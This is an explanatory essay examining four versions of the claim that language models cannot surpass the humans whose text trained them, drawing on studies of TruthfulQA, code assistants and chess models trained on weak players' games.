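# Average, best, pooled or inferable: four versions of the claim that language models cannot exceed the humans they imitate

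## What are the four versions of the imitation-ceiling claim?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a stretch of text continues. Developers make one by adjusting a large neural network, step by step, until its predictions fit an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with some further training. The imitation-ceiling claim is that a language model can at best equal the people whose writing it was trained on. This is a natural thought, since the basic training consists of matching what those people wrote. If it holds, larger models and more text will improve the technology only up to some human level.

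The claim appears in both conversation and research papers. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Patel suggested to Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that predicting text might let a model match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever granted that on the surface it looks as though "you can only copy people", but he disputed the claim. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also dispute the claim, and they describe the limit as the performance of an expert. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on the safety of predictive AI, accepts a version of the claim, arguing that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the capability of the human or humans imitated. The essay *On the future of language models* (2023) makes a milder claim, predicting only a slowdown near "(peak) human performance".

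The claim that language models cannot exceed the humans they imitate is ambiguous, because an expert, the imitated humans and peak human performance are different limits. In *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky asks whether the difficulty of predicting internet text tops out at human intelligence or at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it, and he answers that it tops out at neither. "Humans" can mean the typical contributor to the text (the average-writer ceiling), the most skilled contributor (the best-writer ceiling), or all the contributors with their knowledge combined (the pooled-knowledge ceiling). A more cautious sceptic can leave humans out of the claim and say only that a model cannot learn what its text does not imply (the inferable-from-text ceiling). Stating these ceilings exactly requires first knowing what the training does.

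### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) likens it to autocomplete. The network reads a text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network slightly so that it would give the actual next token more probability in similar contexts.

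The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. In base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. Training lowers the average loss over the whole collection of text.

A small medical case shows what the lowest possible loss requires. Suppose many case reports open with the same description of a patient, and 70% of them go on to call the infection viral while 30% call it bacterial. A model that gives probability q to "viral" has an average loss of

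−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q).

At q = 0.99 this comes to about 2 bits, because the model does very badly on the 30%. At q = 0.5 it is 1 bit. The minimum, about 0.88 bits, lies at exactly q = 0.7. So the ideal predictor does not simply back the majority; its probabilities match the proportions in the text. (The 0.88 bits that remain are the irreducible loss, which no predictor can remove.)

Zhang and colleagues state the general result for k writers, each equally likely to have answered any given question x. If writer i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x), then the model with the lowest loss gives y the probability

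(1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x),

which is the plain mixture of the writers. Under these assumptions, a short proof shows that answers drawn from the mixture earn only the writers' average score. Real text is lopsided, since lawyers write more of the text about law. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, therefore let each writer's weight in the mixture depend on the question.

None of this describes what goes on inside the network. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, although a person doing a sum is thinking about neither. Training to predict text likewise shaped the model, but the resulting mechanism could be almost anything that predicts well. The fact that a model "only predicts the next token" therefore doesn't by itself limit its skill, and an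 argument for a ceiling has to be based on what the text contains.

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text, so it may well continue a user's instruction instead of following it. Bowman explains that a user can get a translation by writing an unfinished sentence, such as "The translation of 'cat' in French is", for the model to complete. Changing the output by changing the text the model continues is called conditioning. The opening text also affects whose writing the model continues. An expert author is more likely if the opening reads like a hospital case conference than if it reads like a forum post, and the probabilities of the possible diagnoses shift accordingly.

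The answer also depends on temperature, a setting that governs how a program picks an answer from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the program samples from those probabilities unchanged, so the model in the example writes "viral" 70% of the time. For other temperatures T, the usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5 the share of "viral" rises to about 84%, and near 0 the program picks the most likely answer practically every time. If "viral" is the right diagnosis, lowering the temperature from 1 to near 0 raises accuracy on this case from 70% to nearly 100% without changing the network, so a claim about what a model "can do" has to take temperature into account.

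Developers usually train a model further before they release it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to match high-quality demonstrations that people have written for the purpose. In training on human preferences, people compare or rate the model's answers, and the training strengthens the kinds of answer they prefer. Sutskever told Patel that the human feedback is used to train a reward function, a program that scores answers, and that the reward function and the model then interact automatically.

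### The four limits

R(i) is the score of writer i on a task, and R(model) is the model's score. In this invented example, the task is to diagnose 100 test patients from written notes, and three doctors wrote everything the model learned from. The figures exclude lucky guesses. Fifteen cases are mixed, meaning the diagnosis requires facts from two specialties. Ten more depend on a pattern in the published case reports that no doctor has noticed.

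| Correct diagnoses | Heart (25) | Skin (25) | Nerves (25) | Mixed (15) | Unnoticed pattern (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 25 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Dermatologist | 10 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Neurologist | 10 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The average-writer ceiling is the claim that a model does a task no better than the average of the people whose text it learned from:

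R(model) ≤ mean R(i).

In the example the limit is 50. This is an average of scores, which is easy to confuse with the score of an averaged answer. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 120, each is off by 20, but the average of their guesses is exactly right. A model that reproduces a crowd's averaged answer can therefore beat the average member of the crowd by a wide margin. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, treats the average score and the averaged answer as separate grades of "superhuman" and points out that the averaged answer may be better or worse than the best individual's. With guesses of 100 and 130, for example, the average is 115, which is worse than the first guess.

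The best-writer ceiling puts the most skilled writer in place of the average one:

R(model) ≤ max R(i).

Here the limit is 60, the cardiologist's score. Zhang and colleagues call the opposite case "transcendence", where the model outscores every individual source of its training data (R(model) > max R(i)).

The three doctors together cover every ordinary specialty, so if every patient saw the right specialist, they would diagnose 75 patients instead of 60. This corresponds to Cunningham's strictest grade, "super-strong", which compares the computer with whichever human is best on each question. Abreu and colleagues list three ways a group can outdo its members. It can vote, send each question to the right specialist, or combine what its specialists know, as when a cryptographer and a lawyer work out together whether an embargo on an algorithm would be legal. If the three doctors confer, they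 also solve the 15 mixed cases, bringing the total to 90.

That is the pooled-knowledge ceiling: a model can do no more than all its writers could if they shared what they know. As an inequality,

R(model) ≤ R(group),

where R(group) is the score of the writers answering together. The definition needs some restraint about what the group may do. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), reports on a Google DeepMind paper that sets the threshold for superintelligence at what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. A group with that much time would make discoveries, and its score would then measure future science. The pooled-knowledge ceiling concerns what the writers know already, along with whatever they would work out from it in ordinary discussion.

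The inferable-from-text ceiling leaves the writers' abilities out of it. A model, on this version, can learn only what an ideal reasoner could work out from the text:

R(model) ≤ R(ideal reasoner with the text alone).

The ideal reasoner has read everything the three doctors published, makes no mistakes and has unlimited time, but has never seen a patient. It solves the ten cases that depend on the unnoticed pattern and fails wherever the diagnosis depends on something the doctors learned from seeing patients and never wrote down.

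This reasoner is more powerful than any network someone could build. *On the future of language models* describes a practical limit, the best that machine learning could achieve with all existing text and a large but finite amount of computing. In one of the essay's examples, the task is to find the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. The ideal reasoner gets it right because the rules of arithmetic are in the text and determine the answer, but a network that has to answer in a single pass almost certainly does not. The essay also imagines a predictor with direct access to the "true distribution" of human writing, including what people in slightly different worlds would have written. That predictor could exceed the inferable-from-text ceiling because it has more than the existing text to go on.

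"Humans" could also mean any conceivable human. This reading is not one of the four, but the inferable-from-text ceiling still applies to it, because the model has to build an imaginary person out of the text it has. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a model which predicts people, rather than merely copying them, could produce what no person it has seen could produce, because it may predict a person who does not exist yet. Sutskever similarly replied to Patel that if a model is asked what someone of great insight and wisdom would do, it may extrapolate to a person more able than anyone alive.

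### What a result can refute

Three of the limits form a ladder:

mean R(i) ≤ max R(i) ≤ R(group).

The best-writer ceiling can't be lower than the average-writer ceiling, as a matter of arithmetic. Placing the pooled-knowledge ceiling at least as high as the best-writer ceiling assumes that the group recognises its best member and follows that member's advice when it has nothing better, which real committees do not always do. If the ceilings are in this order, a score above one of them also disproves the lower ones. Diagnosing 70 of the 100 patients disproves the average-writer and best-writer ceilings for this task, but not the pooled-knowledge ceiling, which is 90. A score of 92 would disprove all three. Someone who believes in the pooled-knowledge ceiling can therefore accept every report of a model outscoring individual doctors.

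A low score is weaker evidence for a ceiling than a high score is against one. A ceiling is a claim about what training on text cannot achieve, and a model that diagnoses only 45 patients might just be too small or badly prompted. *On the future of language models* calls existing models "inebriated" versions of the ideal they approximate, because they learn from only some of the text that exists and predict even that imperfectly. Repeated low scores are therefore consistent with any of the four ceilings or with none.

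The inferable-from-text ceiling can be above or below the other three. Suppose that 20 of the 90 cases the doctors could solve together depend on unwritten knowledge, such as how a particular rash feels to the touch. The ideal reasoner loses those 20, gains the 10 with the unnoticed pattern, and scores 80, which is below the group's 90. If only 5 depend on unwritten knowledge, it scores 95 and is above the group. If 60 do, it scores 40, which is below even the average doctor. Cunningham describes both the loss and the gain. In a simple mathematical model of learning, when people write down only some of their observations, a computer that imitates them does worse, on average, than they do on questions outside its training set. But astronomical records might contain a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, and a computer that learned to predict the records could pick it up.

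Either the writers or the ideal reasoner can do better, because the writers have more information and the ideal reasoner reasons better. If the writers also reasoned ideally, they would never do worse than it, since they have both its text and their own experience. So a model could go beyond everything its writers know only if the text supports conclusions that people have failed to draw.

The inferable-from-text version of the claim is true almost by definition because, luck aside, no method that has only the text can beat the best possible method that has only the text. The disagreement is over how high this limit is and whether it is anywhere near what people can do.

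### One task or many, pretraining or the whole system

Two further ambiguities apply to all four versions. The first is how broad the task is. In the diagnosis example, a model that only copied each specialist in that specialist's own field would score 75, beating the best writer by 15 points. It would not beat the cardiologist on hearts or the dermatologist on skin. Its overall score would be higher only because it combines three people's strengths on a test too broad for any one of them. Cunningham gives a similar example from radiology. If a paediatric radiologist labels the children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labels the animals', a model trained on both sets of labels could outperform any single radiologist over the whole collection.

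In a reply to Yudkowsky, Kulveit called GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, "width superhuman" because its task was to model the written output of all humanity, and no single mind suits that job. Kulveit compared it to Amazon's recommendation system, which chooses products for a hundred million customers better than any person could, although a person who studied one customer closely would probably choose better for that customer. This kind of breadth is useful, for example to a patient who does not know which specialist to see. But it refutes the best-writer ceiling only for tasks as broad as the test. A test made up of heart traces would be the relevant evidence on whether a model trained on text can read them better than the best cardiologist.

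The other ambiguity is what counts as "the model". Zhang and colleagues consider only what a model gains from the cross-entropy loss, not from any later training. *On the future of language models* argues that pretrained models level off near human performance, but that fine-tuning and scaffolding each offer a path to superintelligence. Scaffolding is software that feeds a model prompts, passes its output to other tools and lets it search the web or run programs. These claims are compatible because the ceiling applies to pretraining, while the paths beyond it involve the larger system. Bowman gives two reasons why human performance is not an upper bound: models train on far more text than any person reads during pretraining, and in later stages developers reward answers people find helpful, without anyone having to demonstrate such answers.

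Lowering the temperature or rewriting the prompt adds nothing to what the network has learned, so results obtained that way still count as evidence about pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation, as Cunningham notes, but it shifts the model towards imitating the paid contributors who wrote the demonstrations, and they may know less about a subject than the specialists whose writing was in the original text. Training on ratings departs further from imitation because it uses people's ability to judge an answer, and people can often recognise a persuasive paragraph or a clear explanation that they could not have written. Reinforcement learning that rewards the model for results a computer can check goes further still, since the reward need not depend on human opinion.

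Tools change the information available to a model as well as its training. A diagnostic system that can order a blood test and read the result has a fact about the patient that nobody had written down. The inferable-from-text ceiling no longer applies to it, because that ceiling assumes a reasoner with only the text. If such a system outperforms every doctor whose reports it learned from, the blood test may explain part of the difference. Measuring how much would require giving the doctors the same result or running the model without it.

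## Does training on everyone's text produce an average writer?

Zhang and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for the average-writer ceiling in Proposition 1 of their paper. The proposition states only that the best of the writers a model learned from scores at least as high as the model does. Their proof shows the stronger result that, under its assumptions, the model's expected score is exactly the average of the writers' scores.

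### The proof and its assumptions

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each wrote a third of the answers in a model's training text, and get 50%, 60% and 90% of questions right. The predictor with the lowest loss is again the plain mixture of the writers, which averages their probabilities.

The rest of the proof is about scoring. If answer y to question x earns a reward r(x, y), then a predictor f that samples its answers earns on average

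Σ f(y|x) r(x, y),

summed over all possible answers. The sum multiplies each probability by a fixed reward, so averaging the writers' probabilities also averages their scores. This holds for every question, and therefore for a whole test:

R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(i) ≤ max R(i).

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the model scores 66.7%, which is their average. In effect, it picks one of the three at random for each question and gives that person's answer. Its individual answers needn't be mediocre, since a third of them are Cleo's.

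The proof relies on these assumptions:

- Each question goes to a writer chosen uniformly at random, and all the writers face the same range of questions.
- Every possible question has some chance of appearing in training, and the model has unlimited text and can fit any pattern in it.
- The model samples its answers at temperature 1.
- The test scores one answer at a time. (Taking a vote over many sampled answers is a different procedure, which the equation does not cover.)

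Assuming unlimited text favors the model, because a real network may do worse than the mixture. Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption about temperature so that the model can beat the best writer. The weak point in the argument for an average-writer ceiling is the assumption that every writer is equally likely to be answering.

### Inferring the author

In real text, other words surround a question, and some writers are more likely than others to have written those words. A predictor that uses this evidence has a lower loss than one that ignores it. The ideal predictor therefore replaces the equal weights 1/k with the probability of each writer given the context c, which Bayes' rule supplies:

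P(i|c) = P(c|i) P(i) / Σ P(c|j) P(j).

Say the words before the question cite a scientific study, which Ana and Ben do in 5% of their texts and Cleo does in 80%. The weight on Cleo then rises from a third to 0.8 / (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.8), or about 89%. If the citation is informative only about who is writing, the model's expected accuracy is

(0.05 × 50% + 0.05 × 60% + 0.8 × 90%) / 0.9 = 86.1%.

With the same network and temperature, a single cue has lifted the model almost 20 points above the average writer, but not past Cleo. Its score is still a weighted average of 50, 60 and 90, so even a context that only Cleo could have written would bring it no higher than 90%. The model could pass 90% this way only if Ana or Ben were better than Cleo on some questions and the weights shifted to match. Zhang and colleagues mention that unequal weighting might let a model beat its best writer, but leave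 the analysis to future work.

The average has not disappeared, however. Here is the same example with the texts that lack the cue included:

| Context | Share of the text | Weight on Cleo | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a study | 30% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| Does not | 70% | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| All contexts | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The model is more accurate when the cue is present and less accurate when it is absent. These differences cancel out over the contexts as they occur in the training text, so the model is still right 66.7% of the time. But a user chooses the context and can include the cue every time.

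Chess is the easiest place to check whether real networks infer the author, because players have numerical skill ratings (Elo ratings, where higher means stronger). *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) did the inference explicitly, with a separate simple model for each skill group. It selected the model that had assigned the highest probability to a player's moves so far, and used only that model to predict later moves. This predicted them better than taking the most confident prediction from any of the models.

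A single network can learn to do this unprompted. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model on the written moves of 16 million online games, without the players' ratings. Karvonen then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. So the network had learned a good deal about the players' skill by learning to predict the next character.

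The estimate also affects how well the model plays. Karvonen tested this by taking the difference between the network's average activity in strong players' games and in weak players' games, and adding it to the network during play. Against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, this raised the model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3% in games that began from the normal starting position, perhaps because the model was already playing about as well as it could. In games that began with 20 random moves, the win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen tentatively suggests that this gain was larger because random moves resemble weak players' moves, so the unaltered model keeps playing as weak players would.

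### Repeating common errors

A model that can write like Cleo can also write like Ana. If the weights follow the context, models should reproduce errors that are common in their training text and make more errors when the context already contains some. Two studies from 2021 found both effects.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a myth or misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in the training text. They distinguish it from errors such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). A closer fit to the training text should fix the arithmetic errors but make imitative falsehoods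 more common.

The results fit this reasoning. The smallest GPT-3 gave true answers to 37% of the questions, and the largest, 500 times its size, to 20%. One person with internet access scored 94%. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to remove the myth, for example asking where chocolate chip cookies, rather than fortune cookies, originated. The larger models did better on these control questions, so the form of the questions does not explain their lower scores on the originals.

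The 20% is not a measure of the average writer's truthfulness. Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by discarding any that GPT-3 consistently got right. They also set the temperature to zero, so a myth that most texts repeat becomes the model's answer every time, although larger models still did worse when sampled at temperature 1. People who write about broken mirrors and luck are often discussing a superstition they don't believe, so a model that continues such text faithfully can be less truthful than the people who wrote it.

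Lin and colleagues also changed the text that came before the question, using the same GPT-3 network throughout:

| Text before the question | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trivia questions and answers | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Instructions to a careful "Professor Smith" | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

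The jump from 20% to 58% resembles the cue example, but it is less impressive because most of it came from non-answers. The professor's instructions were to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and the scoring counts that reply as true. Still, if the model had withheld answers at random, the share that were both true and informative would have fallen to about 12%. Instead, it rose slightly. The model mostly withheld answers it would have got wrong, which suggests that the network held some information about which answers were myths.

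The other study, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), tested Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI had trained further on public code. When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that ran one step too far, Codex wrote worse code than it did after clean examples. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap between buggy and clean prompts widened as the models grew. Larger models still wrote more correct code overall, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out, but they also got better at matching the quality of the code in the prompt.

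Chen and colleagues think that confusion over unfamiliar input explains little of the effect, because public code is full of such bugs. That explanation fits better with a later test in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), where the potential bug was in the function the model had to finish. Success rates fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1%. But completing such a function requires noticing the problem and working around it, so the drop reflects missing skill as well as imitation.

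In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison. They asked Copilot, a coding assistant descended from Codex, to write a database function, and counted the suggestions that would let an attacker insert commands. Six of 25 suggestions had this flaw. With a safe database function placed above the task, none of 18 did, and with a flawed one there, 17 of 18 did. A comment asking for secure code did not help (10 of 25 had the flaw), and putting a well-known programmer's name at the top made too small a change to mean much (4 of 25). The neighbouring code was much stronger evidence about the author than either label, which is reasonable, since careless programmers also write comments saying that their code is secure.

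Even in 2022, Copilot did not always copy its sources' mistakes. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) tested it on 153 situations in which a programmer had introduced a security flaw. Copilot repeated the flaw in 51 and wrote the corrected version in 39. The comparison favours Copilot, because it includes only cases where the human had failed.

### Later models

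These results are now dated, and they describe models that had received little or no training beyond imitation. Lin and colleagues soon added newer systems to their comparison, including one that the AI company Anthropic had trained to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. On a multiple-choice version of the test, larger versions of Anthropic's model still did worse without that training. Building this context into the model was enough to reverse the trend among the largest versions, which improved with size again.

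Scores from 2026 are hard to compare with the original TruthfulQA scores. *DISCO* (2025) describes an official revision of the test that removed outdated questions and recommended a new format. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports accuracies of 59% to 67% for five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but uses its own scoring method. *TriEval* (2026) tested only 30 of the questions and found that three open models scored between 40% and 83% and had the most trouble with the most widely repeated myths. A version of Anthropic's Claude scored zero because it wrote explanations where the scoring program expected a single letter.

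*MedRedFlag* (2026), a more informative test of recent models, uses real health questions that rest on a misconception. OpenAI's GPT-5 addressed the false assumption in 88% of its answers but also accommodated it in 73%, so at least 61% of the answers both corrected the mistake and partly went along with it. So GPT-5 usually has the right information, but the questioner's framing still influences what it writes. For code, the 2021 figures can't be used to judge current assistants, because their later training rewards programs that work, whether or not they resemble what programmers usually write.

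### The model as a statistical respondent

A philosophical argument about GPT-3 reaches a stronger conclusion, that no prompt can reliably make such a model tell the truth. On this account, the model samples its answers from learned probabilities, which depend on what kind of text the question seems to belong to.

The argument has two parts. First, a model cannot memorise the probability of every possible sentence, so it has to compress them into general patterns. Grammar, style and even programming compress well because they follow rules. Individual facts follow no such rules, so the model tends to lose them and fill the gap with something of the right kind, such as a plausible but wrong date. Second, a reader takes "truthfully" to refer to the actual world, but for a model that has only text, it can only mean consistency with the text at hand. In a detective novel, for example, the true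 answer to "Who did it?" is the one given in the novel. The model therefore produces what is plausible, in training and in use, and more training of the same kind would not change this.

This explains well why GPT-3 invented things, but it doesn't show that prompting for truth is impossible, because a cue can work without referring to the actual world. In the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, the citation raised accuracy only because accurate writers use citations more often. Real text has many such correlations. Encyclopaedias differ from novels in style, for example, and corrections tend to follow errors. The argument is still partly right, because a cue of this kind selects text that looks reliable and so cannot remove an error that reliable writers share.

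### Default behaviour and ability

Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a better prompt, a little further training or a direct change to the network can get it to perform the task, as long as the change draws on abilities the model already has. By this standard, a model that writes like a poor author may still be capable of much more. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this on Maia-2, a chess model that predicts human moves from the position and the players' ratings. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to the lowest rating and finds the best move when set to a higher one.

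Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, were about 96% accurate at every rating setting. The network represented the same facts about the board whether it played well or badly. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only its final layer, which converts the internal activity into a choice of move and holds about 8% of the parameters. On new positions at the weakest settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

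Some of that rise may be new learning, since the retrained layers worked much less well on chess concepts outside their training. But the training targets were moves that Maia-2 already played at its highest setting, and most of the improvement remained when the researchers retrained the layer only on the network's activity at that setting. This suggests that the weak play came mostly from how the network used its information rather than from a lack of it.

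The average-writer claim is therefore best understood as a prediction about how a model behaves by default. Given a bare question, with little to suggest a careful author, a purely imitative model sampled at temperature 1 should do about as well as the people who usually write that kind of text. Where those people tend to repeat a myth, the model should often repeat it too. This matters for anyone who uses a model carelessly or tests it with a single prompt. A better context can make the same model perform well above the average of the people who wrote its training text, so the claim does not describe a limit on ability. However, weighting those writers differently cannot by itself take the model past whoever is best at the question.

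## Can a model that only imitates beat the best person it learned from?

Yes, on some tasks, because a model can leave out the mistakes people make. Pretraining produces a mixture of the writers, with both the right answer and their mistakes in it. If the mistakes differ from writer to writer but the right answer does not, the right answer becomes the most likely. Zhang and colleagues worked out when this happens and tested it on chess. Sutskever has made a more ambitious argument, with much less evidence behind it, that a good enough model could work out what someone abler than any of its writers would do.

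### The likeliest answer as a vote

Suppose that on every question in a test, 40% of the writers give the right answer and the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong ones. The mixture of their answers gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 10%. A model that imitates this mixture and samples at temperature 1 is therefore right 40% of the time, which is the writers' average. If the model always picks the most likely answer instead, it is right every time. If different writers are right on different questions, so that each scores 40%, that model beats every writer by 60 percentage points.

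Now suppose that the 60% all make the same mistake. Sampling is still right 40% of the time, but the likeliest answer is always wrong. Lowering the temperature helps in the first case and hurts in the second:

| Temperature | Accuracy with scattered errors | Accuracy with one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the writers, but the right answer needs only a plurality, meaning more support than any single wrong answer. The errors don't have to be evenly spread either. In this example, the right answer loses only if more than two-thirds of the people who are wrong give the same answer.

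Their Proposition 2 links temperature to the vote. Always taking the most likely answer beats the best writer if and only if, for some temperature below 1, sampling at that temperature or any lower one also does. As the temperature falls towards 0, the sampling probabilities converge on the most likely answer, so the model's score converges to the score from always taking that answer. If that score is higher than the best writer's, the model's score is too at any low enough temperature. The proposition does not guarantee that the most likely answer is any good, which depends on the writers' errors.

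A model that always gives the likeliest answer is right whenever the most common answer among the writers it learned from is right. If a misconception is the most common answer to 15 questions out of 100, the model scores 85. That beats the best writer if that writer scores 80, but not if they score 90. A writer who scores 90 must get at least five of those 15 questions right, but one person can't change which answer is most common.

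A helpful context can change the outcome, though. In the shared-error example, if the text before the question contains a cue that is twice as common among the writers who are right, the weight on the right answer rises from 40% to 57%. This improves accuracy by 17 points at temperature 1, but near temperature 0 it takes the model from always wrong to always right. At low temperature, a small change in a prompt can therefore greatly help or hurt accuracy.

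Proposition 3 covers a training set written by one author, who knows the best answer to every question but sometimes writes down a random one instead. For example, a bookkeeper who adds perfectly but enters a random digit half the time would write the right digit in 55% of entries (the careful half plus a tenth of the random half) and each of the nine wrong digits in 5%. The right digit is always the most likely one, so a model trained only on this bookkeeper's entries can outscore the bookkeeper by 45 points if it always picks the most likely digit. It has learned nothing about addition that the bookkeeper didn't know. If the bookkeeper also consistently forgot to carry the one, the model would make the same mistake.

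This proves that the best-writer ceiling is not a general law. But the gain is in reliability, and the writers could have achieved it themselves by checking their work or holding the vote. A model that beats the best writer this way is still within the pooled-knowledge ceiling.

Like the proof for the average-writer ceiling, the propositions assume unlimited text. But even in chess, most positions are unique after about the fifteenth move, so there are no votes from several players to combine. The network has to treat similar positions as if they were the same. Zhang and colleagues used a small simulation in which this kind of generalisation works. Five artificial experts sort random points into ten categories, each using a slightly distorted version of the true rule. A simple model then learns from 10,000 points, each labelled by one randomly chosen expert. In effect, no two experts label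 the same point, yet the model beats the best of the five at low temperature, provided the experts' distortions are large enough.

### Models that learned from weak chess players

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on games that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. Each model had 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than a chatbot has. One model's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, another's from players rated up to 1300, and the third's from players rated up to 1500. The models processed the games as text, one character at a time. The text included the moves and results, but not the ratings, the rules or the board.

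The researchers rated the models by having them play Stockfish at three levels of strength. Stockfish first played several hundred games on Lichess against bots that imitate human players, which gave the three levels ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each model then played 100 games against each level and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 model and the 1300 model both reached a rating of about 1500, though a more detailed analysis in the paper puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. That is still a large gain, since under the standard Elo formula a player rated 1450 should take about 93% of the points against a player rated 1000. At temperature 1, neither the 1000 model nor the 1300 model passed its limit, as the theory predicts. The 1500 model did not pass its limit at any temperature.

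To see where the improvement came from, the researchers analysed 100 games that the 1000 model played against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. They compared the moves it made at temperature 0.001 with the moves it might have made in the same positions at higher temperatures:

| Temperature | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top five | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
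| 1 | 22.61% | 56.27% | 37.80% |
| 0.75 | 25.08% | 60.37% | 38.79% |
| 0.001 | 29.61% | 66.86% | 39.95% |

Even at the lowest temperature, the model misses the best move about 70% of the time. Winning chances rise by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders and keeps the reasonable moves.

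They attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity. A 1000-rated player, they argue, resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. As evidence, they measured the entropy of the moves played in common positions, which is 0 if everyone plays the same move and highest if every legal move is equally popular. The players rated up to 1000 disagreed most about the right move, and the players rated up to 1500 disagreed least.

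This is suggestive, but the measure has weaknesses. It covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves. These are openings, the very start of the middlegame, and endgames, so it leaves out most of the middlegame, where many games are decided. It also counts all disagreement alike, whether players make different mistakes or choose between equally good moves. And there are only three groups, in which skill rises as diversity falls, so the comparison can't separate the effects of skill and diversity.

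The experiment also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that a network of this size may only be able to reach about 1500 without being given the board position. The 1000 and 1300 models reached about the same rating despite having different data. If that rating is the limit, the third model would stop there however diverse its data was. Training a much larger model on the same games would help settle this.

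Zhang and colleagues write that the effect offers no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise, and they describe it as "just denoising of errors". They also report that lower temperatures improve language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. That result compares one temperature with another, so it doesn't show that the models beat the people who wrote their training text.

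### Controlling the errors

Abreu and colleagues tested the diversity explanation more cleanly by varying the errors directly. They invented a world of people, places and other things, linked by facts, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed fraction of the facts and had a false belief in place of each of the others. The false beliefs were random but of the right type, so an expert who didn't know somebody's country would name some other country. The experts wrote paragraphs stating their beliefs, and the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the paragraphs.

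With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% of the facts right when it took the most likely answer. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. As in the first voting example, about 20 experts give the true answer for a typical fact, while the other 80 are split among many alternatives, so the true answer gets by far the most votes with only a fifth of the total.

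The experiment shows that a real network can extract the most common answer from messy paragraphs, even when most of what it reads is false. It doesn't show how often this would work on human writing, because the simulated experts made their errors independently. Abreu and colleagues say that nonexperts often share misconceptions, so one can't assume a vote will produce transcendence. GPT-3's reply about the broken mirror was an example of this, since the most common answer was a myth.

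Chess players share errors as well. Maia, released in 2020, is a set of nine networks that predict human moves, each trained on players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. It also shows a position with a tempting wrong move that Maia expects players to keep choosing until they reach a rating of about 1500. In such a position, weaker players choose the blunder most often, so lowering the temperature makes a model that imitates them certain to play it.

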